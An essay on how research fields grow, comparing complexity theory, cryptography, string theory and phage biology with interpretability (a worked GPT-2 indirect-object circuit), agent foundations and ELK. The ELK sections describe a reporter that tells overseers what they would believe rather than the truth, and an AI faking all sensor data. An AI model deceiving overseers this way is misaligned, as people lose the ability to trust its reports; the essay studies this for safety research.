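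To add a problem to the list, a researcher shows that its solutions are quick to check and then finds a *reduction*, a fast procedure for turning any case of a known hard problem into a case of the new one with the same answer. For example, suppose a student knows that it is hard to decide whether a network of n points joined by lines has k points with no line between any two of them, and wants to show that it is also hard to decide whether some n − k points touch every line. If no line runs between the k points, every line has at least one end among the other n − k, and the reverse holds too. The two questions therefore always have the same answer, which completes the proof.

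A newcomer could complete a reduction like this in days or weeks, and a reviewer could check it in an afternoon. Each problem added to the list gave the next person another starting point, so the list had increasing returns. The field grew for decades while its central question, whether every problem in NP can be solved quickly, stayed open.

Agent foundations has proofs but nothing much like this list. A theorem about logical uncertainty does not show the next student how to prove something about counterfactuals. The comparison with complexity theory therefore suggests that agent foundations needs a definition that generates many small, related problems more than it needs a laboratory. The comparison has limits, since complexity theory also grew in computer science departments that were expanding and needed people to teach algorithms.

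**Modern cryptography.** Cryptographers faced a task much like that of a conceptual agenda, which was to turn an informal idea, secrecy, into a definition. For a long time a code counted as secure if nobody had broken it yet. In 1982 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali proposed something stricter. One version of their definition takes the form of a game. An attacker chooses two messages, the system encrypts one of them at random, and the attacker guesses which one it was. The scheme is secure if, for every efficient attacker,

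probability of a correct guess ≤ 1/2 + ε(n),

where n is the length of the key and ε(n) shrinks faster than 1/n^c for every constant c. In other words, looking at the encrypted message gives almost no advantage over tossing a coin.

The definition gave researchers a repeatable routine. They defined security for a new task, such as signing a document, built a scheme, and proved that anyone who broke it could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believed to be hard. When a definition was too weak, someone could demonstrate an attack that it allowed, and others would write a stronger definition.

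Cryptographers could also learn from attacks on real systems which theoretical concerns mattered in practice. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed how to decrypt messages protected by a widely used standard by sending a server altered messages and observing which ones it rejected. Theorists had already defined security against attackers who can submit messages of their own choosing, and the attack showed that this concern was practical. ELK research resembles cryptography in its exchange of proposals and counterexamples, but it has no equivalent attacks on real systems to show which of its worst-case scenarios researchers should take seriously.

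**String theory.** String theorists try to describe all particles and forces, including gravity, as vibrations of tiny strings. Only a few physicists worked on the idea until 1984, when Michael Green and John Schwarz showed that certain mathematical inconsistencies cancel out in one version of the theory. Many others then joined. Bettencourt and Kaiser counted 25,022 authors between 1974 and 2005, and their data show the collaboration network tightening after the 1984 result.

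No experiment could reach the scales at which strings would be visible, so string theorists relied on consistency checks. They could check whether a calculation that should give a finite answer did so, and whether two different routes to the same quantity agreed. Physicists in neighbouring fields could also follow the work, because it used the mathematics of quantum field theory that particle physicists already knew. A student trained in that mathematics could finish a calculation and look for a job in an ordinary physics department.

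Critics of string theory usually charge that it grew without relevance checks. In 2006 Peter Woit and Lee Smolin each published a book arguing that string theorists had produced no testable prediction. Smolin added that their dominance in hiring had crowded out other approaches to quantum gravity. Defenders reply that mathematical consistency severely constrains any theory of gravity, and that string theorists have given mathematicians and other physicists useful tools. The work has had value, but the critics' main point stands, because tools for pure mathematics are not evidence that the world is made of strings.

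This history is encouraging for agent foundations because it shows that correctness checks, shared mathematics and a supply of jobs can sustain a field of thousands of people without experiments. It is also a warning, because such a field can continue for decades without anyone learning whether its theory describes the world. Interpretability faces the same danger, since most of its experiments are correctness checks.

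### The phage group and its summer course

Experimental fields can also need to be built deliberately, as molecular biology was. In the early 1940s Max Delbrück, a physicist turned biologist, and Salvador Luria, a microbiologist, began studying phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. They hoped such simple organisms would reveal how genes work. Alfred Hershey soon joined them.

Phages gave researchers fast feedback. A phage can enter a bacterium, multiply and burst out in about half an hour. A researcher spreads a mixture of phages and bacteria on a plate, leaves it overnight and counts the clear spots where the phages have killed the cells. But laboratories were using different phages and bacteria, so their results were hard to compare. In 1944 Delbrück persuaded colleagues to concentrate on seven phages, named T1 to T7, that infect one strain of bacterium. This agreement, known as the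 phage treaty, made each laboratory's results useful to the others. It resembles the all-or-none agreements that Oliver and colleagues recommend when getting started takes a lot of resources.

In 1945 Delbrück started a summer course on phages at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. In a few weeks it taught newcomers, including physicists with no training in biology, the techniques they needed to begin their own experiments. The physicist Leo Szilard took it in 1947. Seymour Benzer, another physicist, took it in 1948 and went on to map the fine structure of a gene. The course ran every summer until 1970, by which time Delbrück, Luria and Hershey had shared a Nobel Prize.

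In the model's terms, the course raised m, because a few instructors could train a whole class at once, and the treaty raised p. Anyone who grew phages could get fast feedback, but organisers had to set up the course and the treaty that built a community around it. It is hard to say how much the organisers contributed, since phages were cheap, quick and scientifically important, and might have attracted a crowd anyway. The case is good evidence that organising can speed up a field whose problems already suit newcomers, but much weaker evidence about whether a summer course could do the same for a field whose problems do not.

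The treaty also had a drawback. Some phages can lie dormant inside a bacterium for many generations before they multiply, but the seven agreed phages, T1 to T7, cannot. Delbrück doubted that dormancy was real, and experiments on those seven could not have proved him wrong. In 1950 André Lwoff and Antoinette Gutmann, working in Paris with a different bacterium, showed that it does occur.

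## How an interpretability claim is checked: one circuit step by step

Many interpretability researchers ended up studying the same small language model, and often the same behaviour in it, without any agreement like the phage treaty. The model is GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. The behaviour is choosing the right name to finish a sentence about two people. If Mary and John go to the store and the text continues "John gave a drink to", the natural next word is "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification (IOI). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) worked out much of how the model does it. Current models are vastly larger and the result is no longer recent, but it is still a good example of the feedback interpretability researchers get.

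### The task and the measurement

GPT-2 small reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It has 12 layers, each with 12 *attention heads*. A head moves information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, and its *attention* to a position is how much it takes from that position. Each layer also has an MLP, which processes the information at each position separately. Heads and MLPs add their outputs to a running total, which the model converts into a score, or *logit*, for every token that could come next.

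Wang and colleagues measured the *logit difference*, Mary's logit minus John's. *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a notebook that comes with the popular software library TransformerLens, reports logits of 18.09 for Mary and 15.35 for John on one such sentence, a difference of 2.74. A difference between logits is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, so Mary should be e^2.74, or about 15.5, times as likely as John. The model's probabilities were 70.07 per cent for Mary and 4.54 per cent for John, which gives the same ratio apart from rounding.

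Subtracting one name's logit from the other's isolates how strongly the model favours one name over the other. Whatever leads the model to predict a person's name at all raises both logits about equally, so it cancels out. Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates, filling in common names, places and objects. Across 100,000 sentences, the average logit difference was 3.56, and the model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3 per cent of the time.

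### Activation patching

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, define *activation patching* as overwriting some activations during one run of a model with activations saved from a run on a different input. For this task it works as follows:

1. Run the model on the sentence in which John gives the drink, and record the logit difference.
2. Run it on the same sentence with the second "John" changed to "Mary", so that the right answer is now John. Save the activations.
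3. Run the first sentence again, but overwrite one component's output with the saved output from the second. Let everything after it recompute as usual.

If the model's preference moves from Mary towards John, that component carried information about who gives and who receives. In *Attribution Patching*, Neel Nanda considers showing that an activation is enough to produce the other answer much stronger evidence than showing only that the model does worse without it.

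Wang and colleagues' results for four heads in layers 7 and 8 provide a calculation to work by hand. On normal sentences, the logit difference was 3.55 (the small discrepancy with 3.56 comes from using a different sample). They then overwrote the four heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which the two people had swapped roles, and the difference fell to −3.16. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, where M is the measured quantity, the effect of the patch is

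M(normal run) − M(patched run) = 3.55 − (−3.16) = 6.71.

Swapping the roles in the whole sentence would, by symmetry, turn 3.55 into −3.55, a change of 7.10. Patching the four heads produces a change of 6.71, or about 95 per cent of the full switch. Patching the earlier heads that supply their information, or the later heads that act on it, can also have a large effect. The 95 per cent is therefore not the four heads' share of the computation, and the percentages for different groups of heads need not add up to 100.

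Wang and colleagues next asked what information the four heads carry. They suspected two signals, one for the repeated name and one for its position, and built sentences that changed each signal separately.

| Logit difference after patching | Position signal intact | Position signal reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Name signal intact | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Name signal random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Name signal reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

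They found that 2.31p + 0.99n approximates all six results, where p is 1 if the position signal is intact and −1 if it is reversed, and n is 1, 0 or −1 for an intact, random or reversed name signal. For an intact name and a reversed position, the formula gives −1.32, and the measured value was −0.99. The average error was 7 per cent of the normal logit difference. Position evidently matters more than twice as much as the name. But they derived the formula from these same six results, so it summarises them and is not a successful prediction.

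### The 26 heads

To find the rest of the circuit, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with *path patching*, which changes only what one component sends to another. They sorted 26 heads into seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2 | Copy information about each word to the position after it |
| Duplicate Token | 3 | Detect that "John" has appeared before |
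| Induction | 4 | Detect the repetition by another route, using the Previous Token Heads |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | Carry this to the end of the sentence and turn the Name Movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name Mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Copy the name if the Name Movers are missing |

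Each label was a testable guess. If Name Movers copy whatever they attend to, they should copy any name, not just the right answer. For each of the three heads, the name it was attending to was among the top five predictions more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

In another test, Wang and colleagues removed all three Name Movers, but the logit difference unexpectedly fell by only 5 per cent because other heads, called Backup Name Movers, took over. They suspect that this redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. The redundancy also makes the circuit's boundary partly a matter of choice. They describe their cut-off for Backup Name Movers as arbitrary, and the abstract in the conference listing for *Interpretability in the Wild* gives the number of heads as 28.

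### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The heads found to matter may not be the whole explanation, so Wang and colleagues proposed three tests of the circuit. F(M) is the average logit difference of the full model, and F(C) is the average logit difference of the circuit alone, with every other head's output replaced by its average over sentences containing three unrelated names.

*Faithfulness* requires the circuit's score to be close to the full model's. The model scored 3.56 and the circuit alone scored about 3.10, or 87 per cent of that, a gap of 0.46. A simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative heads, was less complete but did better on this test, with a gap of just 0.1.

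*Completeness* requires the circuit and the model to stay close when researchers remove the same heads from both. For any set K of heads in the circuit,

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Removing random sets or whole classes produced only small gaps. However, a search that added heads to K one at a time, choosing those that widened the gap most, found a gap of 3.09, almost as large as the model's entire logit difference. The sets it found mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not say what their explanation was missing.

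*Minimality* requires every head in the circuit to make a difference in at least one setting. All 26 did, though for some the difference was barely 1 per cent of the original score.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model finds the right name by ruling out the repeated one, repeating both names should cause errors. When they inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", which repeat the right name, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent when the extra sentence repeated John instead. This is good evidence that the explanation captures something real, although they concede that someone could have thought of this test without it.

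So patching quickly shows whether a component matters here, but checking whether the circuit is the whole explanation takes much longer, and in this case it turned out to be incomplete.

### Time, cost and the size of a project

A single patching experiment takes two prompts and three runs of the model, as *PatchLens* (2026) explains. Each new component then needs only one more run, because the saved activations can be reused. Testing all 144 heads takes 144 runs, and the TransformerLens notebook also tests 12 layers at 15 positions, which takes another 180. The model is small enough that either sweep takes seconds or minutes on the kind of graphics processor Google lends out for free. The notebook describes "extremely short feedback loops" as one of the most fun parts of the work.

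The number of runs needed rises steeply with model size. GPT-2 XL, a larger version, has 1,200 heads, so testing each one at every position in a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 runs. Nanda's *attribution patching* estimates all those effects from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation used in training to find how small changes would affect the output. He estimates that this reduces the computation about 30,000-fold. The estimates are decent for single heads but poor for large activations such as the running total, so he recommends using them to generate hypotheses that slower methods can test.

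A newcomer working alone could do some of this, but not all. The notebook recovers the outline of the circuit with generic tools, though its first pass misses the backup heads, and *How to transformer mechanistic interpretability in 50 lines* teaches a similar patching experiment in very little code. The original study needed five people. Bau Lab's *Circuit Discovery* lists its first author, Kevin Wang, as a Harvard freshman, but he did the work at Redwood Research, a nonprofit, with more experienced co-authors. His case shows that a beginner could contribute to leading work as part of a team.

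Interpretability work also divides by head, layer, behaviour or model into projects that don't have to wait for one another. Wang and colleagues left open what the MLPs do, what determines where the S-Inhibition Heads attend, and how GPT-2 medium performs the task. Another group studied how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a number above 41, and a third studied how a four-layer model fills in the documentation of computer code.

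Researchers partly created this decomposability by choosing convenient problems. Wang and colleagues picked IOI in part because a simple algorithm solves it. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives similar reasons for returning to it: the answer is a single token, success is easy to score, the sentences vary in controlled ways, and earlier findings allow comparison. A model's attempt to mislead its user has no single correct next token, so it would be much harder to study this way.

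Published circuits can also be used to test later methods. *IBCircuit* (2026), for example, tests an automatic method partly by whether it finds circuits that people had already described. This reuse is a source of increasing returns, but it has two drawbacks. A method may score lower for finding something real that the original researchers missed, and AI systems can now recite published circuits. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces GPT-5's description of the IOI circuit, which lists attention heads "reported" in earlier work and wrongly credits that work to Anthropic. Asking an AI agent to find this circuit is therefore a poor test of whether it can discover new ones.

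### Lists of open problems

Tools and examples help newcomers only if they know what to work on. In 2022 Neel Nanda, who had worked on interpretability at Anthropic, began publishing *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a series of posts that grouped possible projects into areas such as toy language models, circuits in real models, algorithmic tasks, training dynamics, image models and reinforcement learning. He also gave a talk, *Concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability*, which he told the audience was "in part an ad" for the series.

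Readers then organised the problems further. One made a *Spreadsheet for 200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability* so that people could scan the whole list, find collaborators and avoid duplicating work. An online tracker, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, let users filter the problems by difficulty and had columns for finished work, projects in progress and people who wanted collaborators or mentors. A student could therefore choose a problem of suitable difficulty and check whether anyone else was working on it before contacting a researcher.

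Like the catalogue of NP-complete problems, Nanda's list supplies many small tasks of a familiar kind, but it has weaker increasing returns because solving many of its items doesn't make the others easier. It also went out of date quickly. When Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published its own project ideas more than a year and a half later, it said that Nanda's list had been very useful to people entering the field but that many of its ideas were no longer at the frontier of research. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) later set out an agenda for the field in a machine learning journal.

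It is unclear how many of the 200 problems led to finished work, or how many of the people who solved them would have entered the field anyway. The list is better evidence that interpretability could be divided into projects than that publishing them made the field grow.

### Later tests of circuit claims

Researchers were still finding gaps in the IOI explanation four years later. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the circuit makes the same mistakes as the model. The circuit scored 0.956 on a version of the faithfulness test in which 1 means a perfect match on average. It agreed with the model on 99.5 per cent of the sentences the model got right, but on only 15.2 per cent of those the model got wrong. The model made just 884 mistakes in 100,000 sentences, so these disagreements barely affected the average.

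Zhang and colleagues then searched for the missing parts. They added 63 combinations of a head and a position, which raised the share of mistakes that the circuit reproduced on new sentences from 14 to 75 per cent. Agreement on correct answers fell by less than half a percentage point. Random additions of the same kind reproduced at most 41 per cent of the mistakes. Some of the added heads carried information about the object being given. When Zhang and colleagues replaced that information with what the heads would carry if the object were a snack, the circuit switched back to the right name in 107 of the 137 newly reproduced mistakes. The original explanation has no role for the object, which is a serious omission if the purpose of interpretability is to explain why models fail.

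The faithfulness score also depends on how researchers disable the rest of the model. The same circuit scored 0.644 when Zhang and colleagues replaced the other heads' outputs with outputs from a different sentence instead of with averages.

There is a more general limit to testing components one at a time. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, consider an earlier component with activity a and a later one with activity b. Suppose that a is normally a₀ and that, when only the earlier component changes, the later one responds with b = ma + c. Now add this term to any formula for the model's output:

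λ(a − a₀)(b − ma − c).

The first bracket is zero if a researcher patches only the later component, because a stays at a₀, and the second is zero if the researcher patches only the earlier one. No single patch can therefore reveal the extra term, however large λ is. The problem grows with the number of components. A cubic formula for two components has 10 adjustable coefficients, and single patches can determine 7 independent combinations of them. For five components, single patches can determine only 16 independent combinations of 56 coefficients.

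Real models are less tidy than this, and in the 185 cases Kadu and colleagues examined, single patches gave only weak evidence about these interactions. They also tested one link in the IOI circuit by changing both ends. Changing an S-Inhibition Head while holding the Name Mover's output fixed altered the Name Mover's effect by a median of only 2.62 per cent. They call the result exploratory, but it supports reusing the original measurements for that link.

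Newer circuits tend to be less tidy. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) applies Wang and colleagues' three criteria to a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. A circuit of 79 heads kept about 60 per cent of the model's margin in favour of the right answer. Closing the gap took 189 heads, but that circuit outperformed the full model, so it was not an exact account of what the model does.

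### Larger models and common standards

In large models, researchers increasingly trace features instead of whole heads. In 2025 Anthropic researchers introduced *attribution graphs*, which they used on models including Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first train a replacement that imitates the model's MLPs using features, only a few of which are active at once. The replacement is a relative of the sparse autoencoder, a tool for splitting activations into features. For a single prompt, they then calculate how strongly each active feature directly influences later ones and draw the result as a graph. Newcomers can explore such graphs on a public website without training the replacement themselves.

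Barez and colleagues point out that the replacement only approximates the MLPs, so a graph may show only part of the mechanism. They also note that researchers have to prune or group the graph's many nodes before anyone can understand it. The method also treats attention patterns as fixed. In the IOI circuit this would hide a central step, because the S-Inhibition Heads work by changing where the Name Movers attend.

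According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in a behaviour. They also think researchers too often report favourable examples and leave out simple baselines. They propose judging every method on five dimensions: whether its importance scores match the effects of real interventions, how much of the behaviour it explains, whether the findings hold after changes such as rewording the prompt, whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour, and whether people can understand and use the explanation.

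Two of their formulas are easy to apply to IOI, though the results would be of little use without the other experiments. Sufficiency is the circuit's score divided by the model's, or 3.10 / 3.56 = 0.87. Necessity is the share of performance lost when the components are removed. The three Name Movers are among the heads with the largest direct effect on the answer, but their necessity is only 0.05 because the backups replace them.

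A student can test every head in GPT-2 small in an afternoon, but the full framework takes longer because it also calls for repeated runs, baselines, control behaviours and human participants. To test whether an explanation helps people, researchers would have to compare how well participants predict the model's behaviour, or repair its errors, with and without the explanation. Wang and colleagues ran no such study. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that their pass marks may lack a theoretical basis and that a full evaluation could be too expensive for large projects.

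## How agent foundations and ELK test ideas: proofs and counterexamples

Researchers in agent foundations and on the original ELK problem mostly test ideas with proofs and counterexamples, without running a model. They can sometimes find a counterexample as quickly as they could get a result from a patching experiment.

### The Löbian obstacle

The best-known problem in agent foundations is about a machine that must decide whether to trust its replacement. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described it in 2013. Suppose a computer controls the sluice gates of a reservoir, and its goal is to keep the town below from flooding. It takes an action only if it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action keeps the town dry. T contains basic arithmetic and some facts about gates and water. Engineers now offer a faster controller that follows the same rule and uses the same system, and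 the old controller must decide whether to hand over the gates.

It can't work out in advance everything the new one will do, because then the new one would be no improvement. It has to reason in general terms:

1. The new controller will open a gate only if T proves that opening it keeps the town dry.
2. If T proves that opening a gate keeps the town dry, then opening it does keep the town dry.
3. So whichever gate the new controller opens, the town will stay dry.

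The old controller can confirm step 1 by reading the new one's code. Step 2 looks harmless, since it only expresses confidence in T. But the old controller also reasons in T, so T has to prove step 2 about itself. Write □φ for "T proves φ". The controller needs □φ → φ for every sentence φ of this kind. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that

if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

In other words, unless T can prove φ, it can't prove that a proof of φ in T would guarantee that φ is true. If T contained step 2 as a general principle, it would prove that opening any gate at any time keeps the town dry, even opening all of them in a storm.

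The proof uses a method of Gödel's to construct a sentence ψ that refers to itself and amounts to "if T proves ψ, then φ". Suppose T proves ψ. Checking a proof is mechanical, so T can also prove that it proves ψ, and from these two facts it can prove φ. T can prove each of these steps, so it proves □ψ → □φ. Now assume that T also proves □φ → φ. Together, these give □ψ → φ, which is what ψ states, so T proves ψ. It can therefore prove □ψ as well, and φ follows.

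The old controller could still wait for its successor to find a particular proof and then check that proof itself. But it would have to check every decision for as long as the successor ran, so it would never really hand over control.

### Replies to the obstacle

One reply is to let each controller trust a slightly weaker system than its own. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the principle that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same principle about T₁, and so on. A controller that uses T₁₀₀ can trust a successor that uses T₉₉, and Löb's theorem does not apply because neither has to trust its own system. However, the sequence ends at T₀ after 100 handovers, and each new controller has a weaker logic than the one before, although successors were meant to be improvements. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found more complicated constructions in which the sequence never ends, but they considered the problem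 only partly solved.

A second reply is to drop step 2. The controller could approve any successor that takes only actions T proves safe and builds only successors with the same restriction. This works, but every later controller must also use T, even if someone finds a better system. The old controller also approves the design without concluding that the town will stay dry, even though that conclusion was the reason for wanting a proof.

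Other people doubt that a practical AI system would need proofs. Humans trust their own future reasoning without them, and developers could prevent a system from rewriting the part of itself that decides what to trust. Those who think the problem matters answer that small risks accumulate. If each self-modification has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the system's goal, a system that makes a million of them has a 37 per cent chance of keeping its goal intact. This calculation assumes that the risks are independent and that no later version repairs an earlier mistake, and a sceptic could reject either assumption.

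### Logical induction

An agent that relies on probabilities instead of proofs has to assign probabilities to logical claims, and standard probability theory does not provide a way to do this. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. In logic, any true statement implies any other, so 1 + 1 = 2 implies this fact about π. Probability theory requires a claim to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. A perfect Bayesian would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without calculating anything.

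*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) approaches the problem through an imaginary stock market. Each logical sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and a reasoner's probabilities are the prices. A probability of 50 per cent means that anyone can buy or sell the share for 50 cents. Meanwhile, a slow process keeps publishing theorems. A *trader* is a strategy that uses the price history to decide what to buy and sell each day. It is *efficient* if the time it needs on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

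At any moment, the published theorems leave many possibilities open, and a trader's holdings have a value in each of them. A trader *exploits* the market if those values never fall below some fixed limit but have no upper limit. The prices form a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader exploits the market.

For example, suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has spent $5 and holds shares worth $10. By day 1,000 it has made $500 without ever risking more than $5, so these prices fail the test. A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. If a theorem shows that at least one of two sentences is true, and they are priced at 20 and 30 cents, ten shares of each cost $5 in total and must be worth at least $10, even if nobody ever finds out which one is true.

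Garrabrant and colleagues proved that for any process that publishes theorems, some algorithm computes the prices of a logical inductor. Their algorithm simulates an economy of traders and uses a fixed-point theorem to find prices that none of them can exploit. They then derived many other properties, often by constructing a trader who would profit if the prices lacked the property. For example, if the price of a sentence kept swinging from below 40 cents to above 60 and back, a trader could buy below 40 and sell above 60, making at least 20 cents each time. The price of every sentence must therefore eventually converge.

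Some of the other results are less obvious:

- **Patterns.** Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but takes longer and longer to run and nobody can prove the general rule. A logical inductor eventually becomes confident by day n that the nth output will be one of the three, perhaps long before anyone could run the program to find out.
- **Apparent randomness.** If the digits of π are hard to predict, it learns to assign about 10 per cent to the claim that a given distant digit is a 7.
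- **Paradox.** Consider a sentence that is true only if its own price on day n is below 80 cents. For sentences like this the price approaches 80 cents as n grows, so closely that no efficient trader can tell which side of 80 it will fall on.

The result on self-trust bears most directly on the Löbian obstacle. Garrabrant and colleagues summarise it roughly as

E_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p.

If a logical inductor conditions on later assigning φ a probability above 95 per cent, it already assigns φ a probability of at least about 95 per cent. This resembles step 2 in the controller's argument, but Löb's theorem doesn't rule it out because it concerns probabilities and makes an exception for paradoxical sentences. A logical inductor still doesn't establish that arithmetic is consistent, although it will assign a high probability to the claim that any particular computation won't produce a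 contradiction.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter paper on the same work, describes this as the reasoner's strong trust in its own reasoning process. But the theorem covers a reasoner's trust in its own later beliefs, not in a successor with a different design. A logical inductor also doesn't choose actions, so it could not operate the sluice gates. The gap was still a research topic in 2026, when Abram Demski offered to supervise work at MATS, a ten-week research fellowship, on when one limited reasoner should trust another.

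### The diamond in the vault

Christiano and colleagues set the ELK problem in the SmartVault, an automated vault that guards a diamond with robot arms and other devices. One model, the *predictor*, takes camera footage and a planned sequence of actions and predicts what the cameras will show afterwards. To predict well, it presumably has to represent where the diamond is. A second model, the *reporter*, reads the predictor's internal activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People label cases where they are confident of the answer, and developers train the reporter to match those labels.

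At least two different reporters would match them. A *direct translator* converts what the predictor represents about the diamond into an answer. A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the footage would believe and reports that.

| Case | Truth | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe and visible | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No | No | No |
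| A thief takes it behind a fake image | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Training rewards a reporter for matching the labels, which the human simulator does in every row. The direct translator always matches the truth, provided that the predictor has detected the theft. Both reporters score 1,000 on 1,000 training cases with no hidden thefts, but if ten of the cases contain hidden thefts, the direct translator scores 990 while the human simulator still scores 1,000. Mistakes in the labels therefore push training towards the human simulator.

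Adding ordinary test cases doesn't help, because people must already know the answers to them. Researchers studying GPT-2 small didn't have this problem, because they knew the right name was Mary.

### The builder and the breaker

In ARC's worst-case method, a *builder* proposes a training strategy, and a *breaker* looks for a situation in which that strategy would produce the wrong reporter. One person can play both roles.

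Suppose the builder proposes staging some thefts. Actors take the diamond and feed a fake image to the cameras, while the labellers watch through extra sensors and label the case "no". A reporter that simulates someone watching the footage now gives wrong answers, so training will penalise it. The breaker replies that training could instead produce a reporter that simulates someone who also has the extra sensors. That reporter would get every staged theft right but miss any theft that fooled all the sensors.

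The builder might next give the labellers AI assistants that point out things they would have missed. The breaker gives much the same answer as before. The predictor comes from an enormous search through possible models of the world, so it may represent events in terms that neither the labellers nor their assistants have worked out. A reporter could simulate the labellers and their assistants, fit every label, and still miss a theft that they could not detect.

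Each proposal reduces the number of undetected thefts, but none removes the underlying problem. Christiano and colleagues considered a series of strategies for building richer datasets, and the counterexamples to them led to ontology identification, the problem of matching the predictor's concepts to human ones.

The breaker's story also needs checking. *My research methodology* (Christiano, 2021) describes a proposal to search for a model of the world that people can understand and that also predicts the video. Christiano's first counterexample was an AI that simulates the world atom by atom and reads the video data straight off the simulated computer. To make the same predictions, a person would need all the facts about atoms. Adding facts about familiar things, such as people, would complicate the model without improving its predictions, so the search would leave them out.

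Christiano then noticed that the story was impossible, because a computer can't run a detailed physical simulation of a world that contains the computer itself. He calls this only a temporary relief, since the difficulty returned when he replaced the atoms with a simpler but still alien set of concepts. He then went back to improving the proposal.

Christiano would count two outcomes of the game as success. In one, the builder reaches a precise algorithm for which nobody can find a plausible failure, and someone should then implement it and see how it works. In the other, the breaker combines many failures into a general account of why the problem might be impossible.

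### What proofs and counterexamples can settle

A proof gives the firmest correctness check in any of the three programmes. Zhang and colleagues could still find missing parts in the IOI circuit, whereas nobody expects to find a gap in the proof of Löb's theorem. But feedback is usually slower, and MATS tells applicants that theory generally takes longer than empirical work to produce results. Researchers also learn less from a failed proof attempt than from a failed experiment, because the claim may be false or they may just have missed the argument.

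A proof doesn't establish that the definition was the right one. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that in research on logical uncertainty "it's not clear what would count as a satisfactory solution". The usual substitute is a list of conditions that a good reasoner should meet. They collected 17, many of which philosophers and statisticians had proposed decades earlier. They designed their algorithm to meet only two, that it be computable and that no efficient trader be able to exploit it, and ten more followed. Yielding so many properties that other people had independently asked for is good evidence for a definition.

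It is weaker evidence that the definition will help anyone build safe AI. Logical induction fails the two conditions an engineer would probably care about most, which are efficiency and the ability to concentrate on the claims that matter for a decision. Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time "abysmal", and they have no computable bound on how long the good behaviour takes to appear. A third failure was unavoidable, because no computable method can be logically consistent in the limit and also become certain of every true generalisation as it sees more examples, so no such method could have met every condition on the original list.

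Relevance is therefore mostly a matter of judgement, which newcomers have to learn from people who already have it. According to the description of Demski's project at MATS, an excellent mathematician with no philosophy might struggle to tell which assumptions and theorems are useful. A beginner in interpretability can also misjudge what is useful, but still finish an experiment that a reviewer will accept.

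Counterexamples take much less work than proofs. Christiano had posted counterexamples to proposals for solving ELK by 31 December 2021, 17 days after he and his colleagues published their report. But nearly all proposals fail, and an experienced researcher who expects 95 out of 100 to fail learns very little from another failure. The reason for the failure is useful only if it suggests a better proposal or applies to a whole family of proposals.

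Even a method that caught half of all hidden thefts would get no partial credit under the worst-case standard. Wang and colleagues could publish an incomplete circuit, but a student whose ELK proposal has been refuted has much less to show an employer.

The line between plausible and implausible stories is also vague. In the discussion under Christiano's post, Rohin Shah asked when a counterexample should make a researcher abandon an approach. People had objected to one of Christiano's earlier methods years before he moved on from it, and Shah saw the later, clearer version of the objection as essentially the same argument. Christiano answered that he treats a story as plausible until someone shows otherwise, and that he had probably always been able to describe how the earlier method might fail. So the game produces objections quickly, but it doesn't determine which of them should change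 a researcher's plans.

Good criticism from outsiders is also scarce. When a reader challenged the mathematical approach that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) later adopted, the ARC researcher who replied called the challenge probably the best critique since that work began and said such thoughtful outside feedback was very rare. This is partly because the field is small, and a larger one would have more people able to play the breaker.

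Even a method that survived every counterexample might not be enough. *Is ELK enough?*, a 2022 post by Adam Shimi on joint work with Alex Flint, John Wentworth and Rob Miles, considers a plan in which an AI permanently replaces all the sensor data with convincing fakes. If the diamond happens to stay in the vault, an honest reporter asked about it would correctly say it is there, but the owners would get no warning that their sensor data was now fake.

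### How far the problems split

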